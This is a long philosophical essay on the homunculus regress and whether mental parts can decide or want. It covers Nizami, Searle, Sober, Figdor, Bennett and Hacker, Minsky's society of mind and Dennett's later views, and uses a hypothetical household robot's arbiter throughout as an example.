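Lance Nizami thinks the whole method rests on a trick, in which Attneave and Dennett merely redefine the word "homunculus". By Nizami's definition, a homunculus has every capacity of the mind it serves, because reading signals, remembering and deciding are what a mind does. A homunculus inside it must have the same capacities for the same reason, so a stupider homunculus is not a homunculus at all. Nizami also asks what operates the functions in Attneave's scheme that the homunculus doesn't.

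The definition doesn't help him as much as he supposes. If only a part with all the capacities of the whole counts as a homunculus, then a theory that contains only adders and comparators has no homunculi, as Attneave and Dennett wanted. Asking what operates the other functions assumes that each needs an operator. The robot's adder has no operator; voltages arrive at its inputs and others appear at its output.

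Nizami also argues that nesting homunculi leads to a contradiction about control. If a homunculus controls two functions, and a smaller one inside it controls one of those, the larger one really controls only the other. The same holds at each level above, so each homunculus ends up controlling a single function. But this seems to be a fair description of delegation. A shopkeeper who hires a bookkeeper stops keeping the books but still serves customers, and the shop still does both.

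His point about anatomy is better. Neurons don't sit inside other neurons, so homunculi made of neurons can't sit inside one another. Nizami compares the scheme to an army division, whose companies belong to battalions on paper but stand side by side on the parade ground, and he thinks Attneave and Dennett have illegitimately swapped nesting for organisation. But the method requires only organisation. The robot's comparator isn't inside its adder either, and the two could be at opposite ends of the chassis. Still, brains tend to be less neatly organised than such schemes suggest. Nizami gives the example of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay for vision deep in the brain, which receives signals from at least six parts of the nervous system. If signals run in all directions, a theorist may have trouble dividing the brain cleanly into levels, whether or not a regress threatens.

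Nizami's deepest objection is that even the stupidest parts still behave. Picking the larger of two numbers, or saying yes or no, is something a whole person does, so the bottom level still contains a little agent. He finds support in the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that nobody knows how to reduce intentional states, meaning states that are about something, such as believing and wanting, to non-intentional ones. On this view, dividing a knower into any number of simple knowers will never produce parts that know nothing.

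People compare numbers, but it doesn't follow that everything that yields the larger of two numbers does what people do. A grocer's scale tips towards the heavier bag, and we don't suppose that it is making a judgment. A whole can also have properties that none of its parts has. Dennett's example is the American flag, which is red, white and blue although its atoms are colourless. The example shows that it isn't absurd for a thing that knows to be made of things that don't. It doesn't explain how such parts produce knowing, whereas physicists can explain a good deal about how colourless atoms make a red stripe.

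Margolis wanted Dennett to analyse the capacities of the whole person into those of the parts "without remainder". The robot's arbiter meets this standard, because once the scores are in, nothing about its choice remains to be explained. Nobody has analysed a person's difficult decision this completely. Attneave's argument shows that inner parts don't have to lead to a regress, but it leaves open whether a person's decisions divide up in this way, so it establishes less than some psychologists have taken from it. Dennett similarly asked his readers to grant only that a successful program proves that a machine can have a certain sort of ability. He didn't claim that people have theirs in the same way.

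In place of homunculi, Nizami proposes emergence, the idea that abilities such as comparing and deciding belong to the enormous mass of neurons as a whole and not to any single neuron. Dennett could agree with most of this, because he too attributes deciding to the organised whole. They disagree about whether anyone can explain how the organisation produces it. Nizami suggests that true emergence may be incomprehensible, not just something people have yet to understand. That would remove the homunculus, but it would also abandon the attempt to explain competence, and the original objection to the homunculus was that it failed to explain competence.

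### Does a circuit need somebody to read it?

The philosopher John Searle raised another objection to the method in 1990. Even if the division reaches adders and comparators, he argued, a circuit adds only if somebody treats its physical states as numbers. In a later book, quoted by Nizami, he wrote, "Without the homunculus, there is no computation, just an electronic circuit." If the brain is a computer and nobody outside it reads its states as symbols, then something inside it must read them, so a theory that removed the homunculus from the top level needs one again at the lowest level.

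The robot's comparator illustrates Searle's point. Suppose it passes on the higher of two voltages. An engineer who takes high voltages to stand for large numbers will say that it picks the larger number, while one who takes them to stand for small numbers will say that it picks the smaller. Measuring the voltages more carefully won't settle which engineer is right, because they agree about every voltage.

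However, both engineers will predict the same behavior from the robot. The voltage from the cleaning scores is the highest, so it closes the switch for the cleaning routine, and the robot goes to the kitchen. This explanation involves no numbers, so it doesn't require anyone to read them. Searle may be right that "computes" describes how people view the circuit, but the circuit's effects on the wheels settle the conflict between the modules, and those effects don't depend on anyone viewing it.

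Dawson reaches a similar conclusion through what cognitive scientists call a functional architecture, the set of abilities a device has simply because of how it is built. It includes the basic operations, the objects on which the device performs them and a control scheme that fixes which operation comes next. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, quoted in LibreTexts, compared specifying an architecture to writing the manual for a programming language. A program can add because the machine beneath it has addition built in, or has simpler operations that together amount to addition. Nothing beneath the architecture has to read the manual. In the robot, the control scheme can be a clock whose ticks send one total after another to the comparator, so it need not be another arbiter even though it determines the order of events.

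Dawson also requires the theorist to be sure that some physical account is available for each basic operation, but not to say what the architecture is made of. Engineers have built the same logic gates out of wires and switches, vacuum tubes, semiconductors and hydraulic valves. Being sure of a physical account is easy for an adder but harder when a psychologist makes "notice what is relevant" a basic operation, because nobody could say with much confidence that a physical account of that exists.

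Dennett considered an argument, much like Searle's, that nothing represents anything except to somebody, so any system of inner representations needs a user outside the system. If that user is part of the mind, no psychology can succeed, because each one will contain a homunculus it can't discharge. Dennett traced the problem back to David Hume, who refused to put a self inside the mind to handle its ideas and then had to explain how the ideas could produce thought without one.

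Dennett's answer was that computers contain something close to representations that "understand themselves". When a computer controls a digging machine, the command to dig passes through a lot of switching and moves the shovel, with no workman in between to understand the order and obey it. He found the same pattern in heredity. DNA is a code that works through the chemical machinery around it. It does not need the kind of reader that seemed necessary if a sperm cell contained a description of a human being instead of the tiny preformed man of the old theory.

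"Understand themselves" is too strong a phrase for what these examples establish, which is that a code can have the right effects without anybody understanding it. Searle could accept this and add that a code with effects but no reader is what he meant by "just an electronic circuit". Dennett thought that refusing to call such things representations was a fussy point about words, and that it risked throwing away one of the most promising ideas philosophers had ever been given. Whether it is only a point about words depends on what someone wants explained. An electronic circuit fully explains how the robot came to clean the kitchen when its modules disagreed. But the adder and the comparator don't explain what makes Tidiness's 7 a judgement *about dirt*, and more than a voltage that rises when the floor is dirty, and adding more components like them wouldn't explain it either.

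## Whether parts may be clever, or want anything at all

Ending the regress by breaking an arbiter into parts requires two assumptions. The first is that each part is less capable than the whole it helps to explain, which was one of the conditions for discharging a homunculus. The second is that it makes sense to say a part recognises, wants or decides something, at least until the theorist replaces it with simpler parts. Some philosophers think the first assumption is unnecessary. Others reject the second because they think no part of a person, however simple, decides anything. Both disputes affect an arbiter with its own aims, because it would be a clever part that wants something.

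### Planets, parasites and little men

Richard Rorty pointed out in 1979 that other sciences tolerate a kind of explanation that philosophers of mind forbid, in which a whole does something because its parts do the same thing. An animal may be able to digest its food because it hosts a parasite that can digest it, and the bodies of the solar system may revolve as they do because the components of their atoms move in the same pattern. The biological example is sound, since cows digest grass with the help of microbes in their stomachs. The astronomical one is doubtful, because a planet's orbit depends on gravity and not on what happens inside its atoms. Elliott Sober remarked in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982) that if such explanations fail only in psychology, it would seem that "stupidity is the mark of the mental".

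Sober suspected that psychology was no exception, so he asked what exactly is wrong with explaining behavior by a clever little man in the head. The explanation isn't bound to be false. If a surgeon opened somebody's head and found a clever little man connecting the patient's senses to his muscles, this would explain how the patient avoided walking into walls and kept up a witty conversation. Nor is the explanation true but trivial, like the one in Molière's comedy that a sleeping potion works because it has the power to bring on sleep. The claim that a little man lives in your head has many startling consequences, though it happens to be false.

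Sober answered that it depends on what somebody wants explained. A token is a particular event, such as the robot's docking at nine this morning, and a type is a kind of event, such as docking. Positing a clever little man could explain why Sober was seeing a page at that moment, but not what seeing is. Similarly, the parasite explains why one animal digested one meal. To explain what digestion is, we must ask what the animal and its parasite have in common, and the answer will be about how living things get energy from their surroundings.

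Sober's distinction explains why naming the arbiter could satisfy the household robot's technician but not someone who asked how a machine can choose sensibly. The distinction also applies to aims. Suppose the robot docks although cleaning has the higher total, and an engineer traces this to an arbiter that favours a quiet house. "It docked because its arbiter wanted quiet" is a good answer to her question about why it docked, but it doesn't explain what having an aim is. Bechtel's verdict that such a homunculus brings no explanatory gain is therefore right when the thing to be explained is a type, such as having an aim, but not when it is a token, such as this one docking.

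Psychologists mostly ask how people in general see or decide, a question that falls between these two. A little man in one patient's head wouldn't answer it, and little men in everybody's heads would answer it only until somebody asked how the little men see or decide. This need not lead to a regress, since the little men might see by means of ordinary nerve cells, just as a parasite digests without a parasite of its own. But then the explanation would depend on their nerve cells, and we could fairly ask why ours couldn't do the same job directly.

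### Figdor's case for repeating a capacity

Figdor goes further and denies that giving a part the same capacity as its whole is a fallacy. A machine lifts boxes partly because its camshaft lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. A monkey learns to swing through trees by grabbing and releasing vines, while cells in its brain release glutamate, a chemical signal, in a process that may underlie the learning. The last example is weak because letting go of a vine and discharging a chemical have little in common except the word "release". The string is a better example. Explaining its vibration by that of its molecules is incomplete, but not necessarily circular.

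Defenders of the ban could reply that the mind is a special case. We already understand vibration, so we can explain a thing's vibration by the vibration of its parts, but we don't understand mental abilities well enough to explain them the same way. Figdor answers that this concedes her point. If the problem is that people don't understand a mental ability, they need to understand it better, and making the parts stupider is not the only way to do that.

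She finds a better way in the case of rotation. People know rotation from spinning tops and ballerinas, and physicists use equations of angular momentum to settle whether something too large or too small to watch is rotating. She thinks mathematical models now play the same role for decisions. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Volunteers press a key to report whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. According to the model, evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of the answers, and the volunteer then responds. A lower threshold produces faster answers and more mistakes, as happens when experimenters tell people to hurry.

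Researchers later used the model to study whether a genetic flaw that also occurs in humans affects how fruit flies decide. Nobody could know in advance that the model would fit flies, so it took experiments to find out whether flies decide. Figdor thinks scientists can ask the same question about a part of a brain, and that if the model fits both the part and the person, they should accept that both decide. Her approach doesn't need a series of ever stupider homunculi, which is why she calls them idle posits. She does not claim that nerve cells are little men, or that her approach explains consciousness.

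It is hard to justify the word "decides" from the equations alone. A grain of pollen jostled by a slow stream until it touches one bank or the other follows the same kind of mathematics, and nobody thinks it has decided where to land. Figdor admits that when a model spreads to a new field, scientists there don't necessarily use its everyday words in the same way. This hardly matters for rotation, because the equations describe all that rotating is. It is much less clear whether deciding consists only of the speed and accuracy of someone's answers.

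Even if they are, the model covers only part of what an arbiter with its own aims is supposed to do. An engineer could replace the robot's comparator with a circuit that gathers noisy readings of the totals until one option leads by a set threshold. The circuit would make more mistakes if she lowered the threshold, and by Figdor's test it could fairly be said to decide. But it would still favour whichever total was larger, and nothing in the model gives it a preference of its own, such as one for a quiet house.

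### Kenny, Bennett and Hacker

The philosopher Anthony Kenny named the homunculus fallacy in 1971. Geert Keil's *Über den Homunkulus-Fehlschluß* (2010) quotes his definition, "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". Kenny was following Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. A literal little man in the head is the crudest case of the fallacy, but on this view a psychologist who writes that the brain "decides" makes the same mistake. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny sides with Aristotle, for whom a human being is a rational animal, against Descartes, for whom a person is a spirit joined to a body.

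Hardly anyone openly reasons that whatever is true of a person must be true of the person's brain. As Keil notes, we don't conclude from the fact that cars roll that petrol tanks do. He therefore treats the fallacy as a critic's diagnosis of what a theorist has committed himself to. Applied to an arbiter, it goes as follows:

1. A theorist explains a person's decision as the result of deciding that goes on inside the person.
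2. "Deciding" applies literally only to what whole persons do.
3. To justify the word, the theorist would have to suppose that there is something sufficiently like a person inside the person.
4. There is no such thing.
5. So the word applies to nothing, and the explanation only looks like one.

Premise 4 is a claim about what is in people's heads, and Sober's surgeon could have refuted it. It might also be false of machines, since an engineer can build an AI system around a central agent with abilities of its own. On Keil's version, then, a clever arbiter is possible, but human beings happen not to contain one.

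Keil also explains why it is hard to give an inner part just one or two mental abilities. Freud described the ego, the id and the superego as parties in a civil war, with the doctor as an ally who helps the weakened ego. To fight in such a war, a part needs interests of its own and must be able to obey or resist orders and make up its mind. It is hard to see how it could do this without a psyche, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The robot's modules avoid this problem because their conflict consists only of three sets of numbers that favour different actions. An arbiter that wants a quiet house in the way its owner might does not avoid it so easily.

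The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker took up Kenny's objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, second edition 2022). They called the error the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part", because it gives to a part what makes sense only of the whole. In their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they explain that they chose the duller name because neuroscientists would laugh at the little man and then write that the brain knows things. They admit that it isn't strictly a fallacy, though they think it leads to bad arguments. Their claim is stronger than Keil's. On their view, "the brain wants" makes no sense, so it can't be true or explain anything.

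Their reason is that it makes sense to say a creature wants or believes something only if it makes sense to describe the creature as behaving in a way that shows it. They are not behaviourists, and they accept that someone can be in pain without showing it. But we learn what "believes" means by learning what believers do. A small child who sees the cat run under the sofa may look for it there and seem puzzled if it has gone. A region of her brain can't do either, so on their view it makes no sense to say that the region believes the cat is there.

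This resembles the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels. Jennifer Hornsby reports in *Personal and sub-personal* (2000) that Dennett drew it in 1969. Bennett and Hacker deny that they are making the same point, because Dennett was separating the mechanical from the non-mechanical. Their point applies even to something wholly mechanical like keeping time, which a clock does but its fusée, the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring, does not.

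Bennett and Hacker's clock also shows a weakness in their argument. A clockmaker could build a wristwatch into a large clock to correct it, and the watch would still keep time. They themselves say that a leg can hurt and a head can itch. So whether a word applies to a part depends on whether the part can do the sort of thing the word describes. They rely on the same standard for computers. They think it is a mistake to say that a computer literally calculates or remembers, but not a mereological mistake, since a computer isn't part of an animal. By that standard, the whole robot doesn't want a clean kitchen any more than its arbiter does.

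Sober drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if logic doesn't rule out clever little men, then Dennett was wrong to call it a category mistake to apply words such as "want" to an object below the level of the person. But Sober's little man would pass Bennett and Hacker's test, since he could presumably move around and speak as a person does. It makes sense to say that he wants something, but that doesn't show it makes sense to say so of a patch of brain tissue or a circuit.

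### "Sort of" wanting

Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007) that nobody needs to attribute fully fledged beliefs and desires to the parts. Part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without knowing much about doctors. He thought it an empirical fact that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness was close enough to justify stretching the words. He also thought that stretching them had helped scientists form hypotheses and break complicated phenomena into manageable pieces.

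Bennett and Hacker answered that the child's belief is a poor model for a brain region's. The child does some of what a believer does, such as saying that Daddy is a doctor and pointing to his office, whereas the region does none of it. They asked whether sort of believing something gives a part a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They also joked that a brain is a sort of ocean, since it has waves. The joke is unfair to Dennett, because brain waves and sea waves share little beyond a name, and he was claiming a likeness in what the parts accomplish. But the question about reasons is fair, because someone who stretches a word ought to be able to list which of the usual conclusions still follow from it.

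To say that the robot's Tidiness module "sort of wants" a clean floor means that its score for cleaning rises as the floor gets dirtier and falls after cleaning. It doesn't mean that the module will try something else if the robot never cleans. Once an engineer has written this down, she no longer needs the word "wants", though it remains a handy abbreviation.

Figdor objects to Dennett from the other side. If every mental word changes its meaning whenever scientists apply it to a part, then no discovery could ever show that a part really remembers or decides, because a defender could always dismiss the finding as not *real* memory. She thinks research has to settle whether the meaning is the same. Gloria Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, presents Dennett's position as a dilemma. If he attributes mental abilities to parts of the brain, he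 commits the mereological fallacy, and if he doesn't, he can't take the intentional stance towards them. She thinks he can escape the dilemma by combining the intentional stance with the design stance, in which a theorist divides a system into parts and explains how each does its job. She also lists ways of avoiding the fallacy that Bennett and Hacker accept, such as using a word in a derivative sense, by analogy, or as a metaphor.

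The analogical route narrows the disagreement a good deal. Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists often extend a concept with good results. The theory of electricity, for example, drew on a comparison with flowing water and became mathematical and testable. Bennett and Hacker object that nothing comparable has come from the intentional stance, but Figdor's evidence suggests that something might. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a model of learning by prediction from data on animals, and suggested that it could also apply to groups of nerve cells. Twenty years later Suri and Schultz used it to simulate how real nerve cells fire. It is therefore no longer obvious that "predicts" has no clear use when applied to nerve cells, though Bennett and Hacker could reply, perhaps rightly, that the equations do the explaining and the word adds nothing.

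### What would decide the matter

Whether "the arbiter wanted quiet" means anything depends on whether someone can say what the arbiter would have to do for it to be true, and what would show that it was false. Suppose the arbiter always adds 5 to docking's total, raising it from 11 to 16, above cleaning's 13. If the dock developed a loud hum, the arbiter would still send the robot there, so the claim that it wants quiet is meaningful but false.

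Suppose instead that the arbiter has a microphone. When the dock begins to hum, it sends the robot on patrol, and when a floorboard on the patrol route starts to creak, it has the robot clean a carpet. The engineer leaves the modules' scores unchanged and blocks the ways of keeping the house quiet one by one, and each time the arbiter finds the quietest option left. Here "it wants quiet" lets her predict what the arbiter will do in situations she hasn't tried, and those predictions could have turned out wrong.

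Bennett and Hacker could answer that the arbiter wants quiet only in a new sense of the word, much as an electric current flows without being wet. Figdor could answer that one sense is enough if the same model fits both the arbiter and its owner. Further tests on the arbiter wouldn't settle this, because both sides would expect it to behave in the same way. They disagree about what else follows from saying that it wants quiet. An owner who wants quiet can say why, can come to regret it, and may be to blame for what she does to get it. The engineer's tests don't support any of these claims about the arbiter.

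The new sense is enough for the engineer to make Sober's kind of report. "The arbiter's preference for quiet sent the robot to its dock this morning" can be a true statement about the cause of one event, and she could check it by disconnecting the microphone and rerunning the morning's events. But finding an arbiter that has an aim doesn't explain what having an aim is. For that, she would need an account that covers the arbiter, the robot and the owner together.

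## The view that no arbiter is needed

Attneave, Fodor and the early Dennett kept homunculi but made them less clever. A theorist can also drop the idea that any one of them is in charge. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, developed such a theory from the early 1970s. Dennett argued in 1991 that consciousness has no central audience, and in 2008 he decided that his earlier account had made the smallest homunculi too docile.

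### Minsky's society of agents

Minsky came to the idea partly by building a robot. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) describes how Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built a machine in the late 1960s with a camera and a mechanical hand, meant to look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. No single method worked. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. The team ended up writing hundreds of small programs. Most researchers then thought of a problem-solving program much as Allen Newell had described it in 1962, as "a single personality" that wanders among its goals like an explorer. In Minsky and Papert's experience, even seeing and grasping involved far too many subtasks for one such program to handle.

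In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of which can think by itself. He told theorists to check at every step that none of their agents is intelligent. Otherwise, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed, which had a person hidden inside.

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder activates other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it on top, and those agents activate others in turn. Someone watching Builder from outside would say that it knows how to build towers, but someone who opened it up would find only switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky called Builder an "agency" when viewed from outside and an "agent" when viewed as one part among others. He thought both descriptions were useful, just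 as a driver treats the steering wheel as a way to turn the car and a mechanic treats it as something that turns a shaft.

Up to this point Minsky agreed with the homuncular functionalists. Builder looks like a small boss, but it controls only building, and only temporarily. When somebody drinks tea while chatting with friends, some agents keep hold of the cup, others keep it level, and others respond to thirst. None of them has the job of drinking tea, which gets done because each agent does its own job and can depend on the rest.

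### Managers that understand very little

The tea-drinker's agents don't get in each other's way, so the example doesn't explain how a mind settles conflicts. Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, thought that specialised agencies use different internal languages and can't understand one another, so each learns to exploit what the others do without knowing how they do it. He also thought that these agencies will come into conflict over limited resources unless others manage the agencies. The managers work from summaries that their subordinates prepare, because the full details would overwhelm them.

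Minsky's society contains arbiters, probably a great many of them, but no single one understands all the other parts and decides everything.

Such an arbiter would be hard to build. Singh quotes Minsky's remark that smaller languages are harder to translate between, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely another agent is to do anything that corresponds. An agent that controls grip, for example, has no equivalent for "thirsty". An arbiter that could understand every part of a mind would need to know more than any of them, and would come close to being a whole mind itself. The household robot avoids this problem only because its modules share one scale.

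Minsky distrusted that solution too, because a sum doesn't show what each number contributed. Cleaning's total of 13 doesn't show that 7 came from Tidiness and 1 from Security, so a part that received just the total couldn't learn which module to trust next time. But he didn't want to ban such sums. He wrote that almost every visible action reflects a decision to stop thinking, and he thought weighted comparisons probably have a large influence at that point.

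Minsky also described ways to settle or escape a conflict without an intelligent judge. One is his Principle of Non-Compromise, which is included in MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, whose definitions come from the 1986 book. Under this principle, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take control. Suppose a child's agent for play has two subordinates, one for building towers and one for knocking them down. While they conflict, play weakens relative to hunger, and the child eventually goes to find a biscuit without any part of the child having decided what to do with the tower. The principle is less helpful at the top of the mind. If play and hunger are deadlocked and no agent stands above them, there is no agent to lose control and no outside competitor to gain it.

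Singh reads the principle differently. On his account, a manager responds to the disagreement by bringing in another agent, whose view of the problem removes the conflict. For example, if Battery favours docking and Tidiness favours cleaning, an agent with the information that the children are about to come home in muddy boots could show that cleaning is pointless until later. This is a better outcome, but the manager has to find the helpful agent, which may take a good deal of judgement.

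### Watching for trouble

Minsky also suggested that some parts of a mind deal only with other parts. In *B-Brains*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he divides the brain in two. The A-brain senses the outside world and acts on it. The B-brain senses and influences only what happens inside the A-brain. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A seems confused, B inhibits whatever A is doing.

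A B-brain can notice that A is repeating itself without understanding A's work, just as an office manager can see that a meeting is going in circles without understanding the subject. Checking for repetition is fairly simple. A program could compare the last ten steps with the ten before them, and a wasp with such a program wouldn't inspect her burrow forty times. But Minsky also has the B-brain make A remember something when A does what B "considers good". That requires B to have some standard of what is good, and the division into A and B doesn't explain where it comes from.

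In the draft chapter for *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky extended this idea to many levels. A simple creature might run on rules of the form "if this happens, do that". He conjectured that an adult mind has Critics and Selectors at each level. A Critic recognises a kind of situation, such as a failed plan or indecision between two actions. A Selector then switches on a set of resources that amounts to a different way of thinking. The person might look for the answer in a different field, turn to another problem or get angry. Minsky suspected that human thinking breaks down up to several times a second, and that people rarely notice because they switch ways of thinking so quickly.

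The Critics face Ryle's problem of fitting a rule to a case, because a Critic has to recognise which kind of trouble it is dealing with. Two Critics may also respond at once, one to signs that the person should try harder and the other to signs that she should give up, which only moves the conflict to the Critics. Minsky could reply that noticing you are stuck is much easier than getting unstuck, so the job still becomes simpler at each step. That is plausible for noticing that you are repeating yourself, but less so for recognising that a friendship has gone wrong. Singh wrote in 2003 that few people had tried to build much of the theory, so at that time it was a detailed proposal with little testing.

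### Why a mind is a poor company

The Single-Self view keeps people from asking how their minds work, and Minsky also lists several practical benefits. Laws and moral codes need somebody to hold responsible for a deed. Saying "I've made my decision" stops a person from endlessly considering alternatives. And a body can only be in one place at a time, so it is natural to think of its owner as one thing.

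He also posed a dilemma against the Self. If a Self did our wanting and thinking for us, we would have little need for minds, and if our minds could do these things by themselves, the Self would be useless. This argument works against a Self that does everything, but not against an arbiter that does only one job, as Attneave proposed for his homunculus.

A popular compromise treats the mind as a company with the Self as its chief executive. Minsky rejected this, partly because a company's employees can learn almost any new job, whereas most parts of a brain are too specialised to do so. A company that takes on more work can also hire more people, but a brain can't. If a brain splits a big job into parts and works on them all at once, it may do each part worse because each gets fewer resources. Minsky called this the Parallel Paradox and concluded that people have to tackle the parts of a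 hard problem mostly one after another.

Minsky's objection to a chief executive of the mind in particular is the Pinnacle Paradox. As an organisation grows more complex, its chief executive understands it less and has to trust more decisions to subordinates. So adding parts to a mind makes it less likely that the one at the top is the source of its competence. The paradox doesn't show that a mind has no chief executive. A chief executive who understands very little of the business can still stop two departments from booking the same hall. Minsky's view that hard thinking goes one step at a time also leaves a role for an arbiter, because something has to determine which step comes next.

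He preferred to compare a mind to a community whose members give their leaders some authority to settle arguments when needed, though he admitted that we know too little to say much about how far the parts of a person cooperate this way. He was more certain that nobody could live long if one part of the mind could take control of all the rest.

### No audience in the theatre

In *Intuition Pumps*, Brockman (1996) quotes Minsky calling Dennett the best current philosopher and adding that he "doesn't understand my society-of-mind theory, but nobody's perfect". Minsky had started by asking how to get intelligent behaviour out of simple parts, whereas Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), had started by asking what happens in a brain when somebody becomes conscious of something.

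Descartes thought that mind and body met at the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain. Dennett (1993) complained that materialists had rejected the immaterial mind but kept the idea of a meeting place. They still supposed that signals about a sight or sound must arrive at some central point in the brain, "where it all comes together", and that the person becomes conscious of it exactly when they arrive. Dennett called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater, and it would need a homunculus as its audience.

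Dennett's alternative is the Multiple Drafts model, which he set out in a joint paper with Kinsbourne. They argue that the brain events that pick out different features of a scene are spread over space and time, and that the order of these events doesn't settle the order in which things seem to happen. In one of their examples, a red spot flashes on a screen and then a green spot flashes a little way off. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway, though they can't have known about the green before the second flash. If there were an inner theatre, the brain would have had to either delay the experience until it had added the movement and colour change, or alter the person's memory afterwards. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that no evidence could decide between these, because the brain keeps revising its drafts and no moment counts as the one when the experience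 occurs.

In Dennett's model, a contest between drafts replaces the judge in the theatre. He also called the model "fame in the brain". A singer becomes famous when enough people know about her and what she does makes a difference to them, without any official declaring her famous. In the same way, Dennett thought, something is conscious when it has gained enough influence over what a person says, remembers and does, and no inner judge has to review it as well.

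Many people will feel sure that they have an inner arbiter, like the imaginary Citizen in Minsky's chapter, who is certain there is a Self inside him because he can feel it making his decisions. Dennett (1993), replying to his critics in *Living on the Edge*, describes somebody who walks into a room full of identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe and has the impression of seeing a great many sharp portraits. Her impression doesn't show that her experience contains a sharp portrait for each photograph, and she can't find out whether it does by thinking about what the room looks like to her. By the same reasoning, the Citizen's impression that he is a single decider doesn't show that any single component of him decides.

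The philosopher John Foster objected that Dennett could deny an inner theatre only because he had already denied the immaterial mind that would sit in it. Dennett replied that positing an immaterial mind gives people only the illusion of understanding how there could be a "central conceptualizer and meaner".

Foster's objection has some force even for readers who don't believe in immaterial minds. A part of the brain could settle conflicts between other parts without being an audience for anything, and neither rejecting Descartes nor the evidence from the spots on the screen rules this out. There may be no fact about exactly when someone became conscious of green, but there is a fact about which button she then pressed. The Multiple Drafts model is a better argument against an inner spectator than against an inner arbiter.

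### "At least one step too early"

Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, wrote that he had changed his mind about how to resist the temptation to put a boss in the head. He still thought his method of dividing homunculi was basically right, but he regretted the connotations of two words he had used, "committee" and "machine".

Dennett pointed out that the parts of a computer don't have to look after themselves. The power supply gives every circuit all the electricity it needs, and a program he called a "benevolent scheduler" shares out processor time among the running programs according to their priority. Even where programs bid for time, the result is an orderly queue. He thought this might be why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. In his view, silicon is as good a material for caring as any other, but nothing inside a computer has to care because nothing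 in it is at risk.

Most cells in the body are probably like sterile worker ants, which do their routine jobs with little competition. Dennett had come to think that neurons, by contrast, must compete for the energy and raw materials they need to thrive, as their single-celled ancestors did. The winners are the neurons that connect more effectively and contribute to more influential patterns of activity. He borrowed the phrase "selfish neurons" from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, and suggested that they work for chemical rewards such as dopamine and serotonin, which they exchange for greater influence in their networks. He did not think that neurons are conscious in any rich sense, since the fungus that causes athlete's foot would then be conscious too.

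This is what he meant by saying that he had stopped the "finite regress of homunculi at least one step too early". In his 1978 account the parts at the lowest level had no wants, but in his 2008 account parts near that level do. A neuron that competes for food and influence is a subagent, and a theorist has to look inside it to find parts that merely follow chemistry.

The aims Dennett attributes to neurons are far simpler than a person's, so his view does not bring back the intelligent homunculus. But he has replaced an inner arbiter that has its own aims with billions of small parts that each have theirs, and none of these is the person's aim.

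This could cause trouble in the household robot. Suppose its designer gives more processing time to whichever module wins most often, and lets the modules make small random changes to how they score, keeping any change that wins them more time. Tidiness might soon score cleaning at 9 when the floor is no dirtier than it was at 7. Its scores would then follow its share of processing time at least as closely as they follow the dirt. Dennett needs something to prevent this in brains. He said that neurons, unlike cancer cells, are still good team players within the larger economy, but he didn't explain in detail what keeps them that way.

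People have questioned the evidence for selfish neurons as well. In an online discussion, *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, one participant couldn't see what mechanism would make neurons gather rewards at the expense of the whole system. Another speculated that many neurons die early in life, so the survivors may be those whose behaviour helped them survive, but doubted that neurons vary enough for this to matter. Someone else replied that they vary a good deal. The participants didn't settle the question. Dennett presented the idea as what he now thought, not as something he had established.

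Dennett's contrast with computers also seems too sharp if it is about having aims at all. The arbiter with a microphone wanted quiet, in the sense that an engineer could predict its behaviour by assuming so, although it never had to compete for electricity. Competing for resources is one way a part can come to have aims, but there may be others. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, Dennett still championed the idea that the brain computes, while insisting that it is very different from a laptop.

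### Gessell and De Brigard on two hierarchies

Dennett repeated and extended the change in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Gessell and De Brigard, two of his former students, think it has more serious consequences than he seems to have recognised.

They first give reasons to agree with him about neurons. In the old model, a neuron is a switch that fires or doesn't. But neurons also pass signals through direct links called gap junctions, release chemicals that affect whole circuits at once, and send one another genetic material that may cause changes in inactive cells. A single neuron may also carry signals about more than one stimulus. These findings are evidence against the switch model, but they don't by themselves show that a neuron wants anything, since a thunderstorm is also complicated and wants nothing. A neuroscientist who says that a neuron seeks dopamine needs to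 show that it will find another way to get dopamine if she blocks the first.

Much of cognitive neuroscience assumes that mental abilities can be matched to brain structures. Gessell and De Brigard object that if Dennett is right, there may be no clean match to find. A psychologist who divides up memory from the top will look for parts that store information and parts that retrieve it. A scientist who works up from the neurons, asking what goals they have, might instead find a network that predicts whether some property *P* is present. *P* may appear nowhere in the psychologist's analysis, and the scientist can go on grouping such networks into larger ones without ever reaching a "storer" or a "retriever". If a brain scanner then shows activity in that network during a memory test, it is unclear which description the activity supports.

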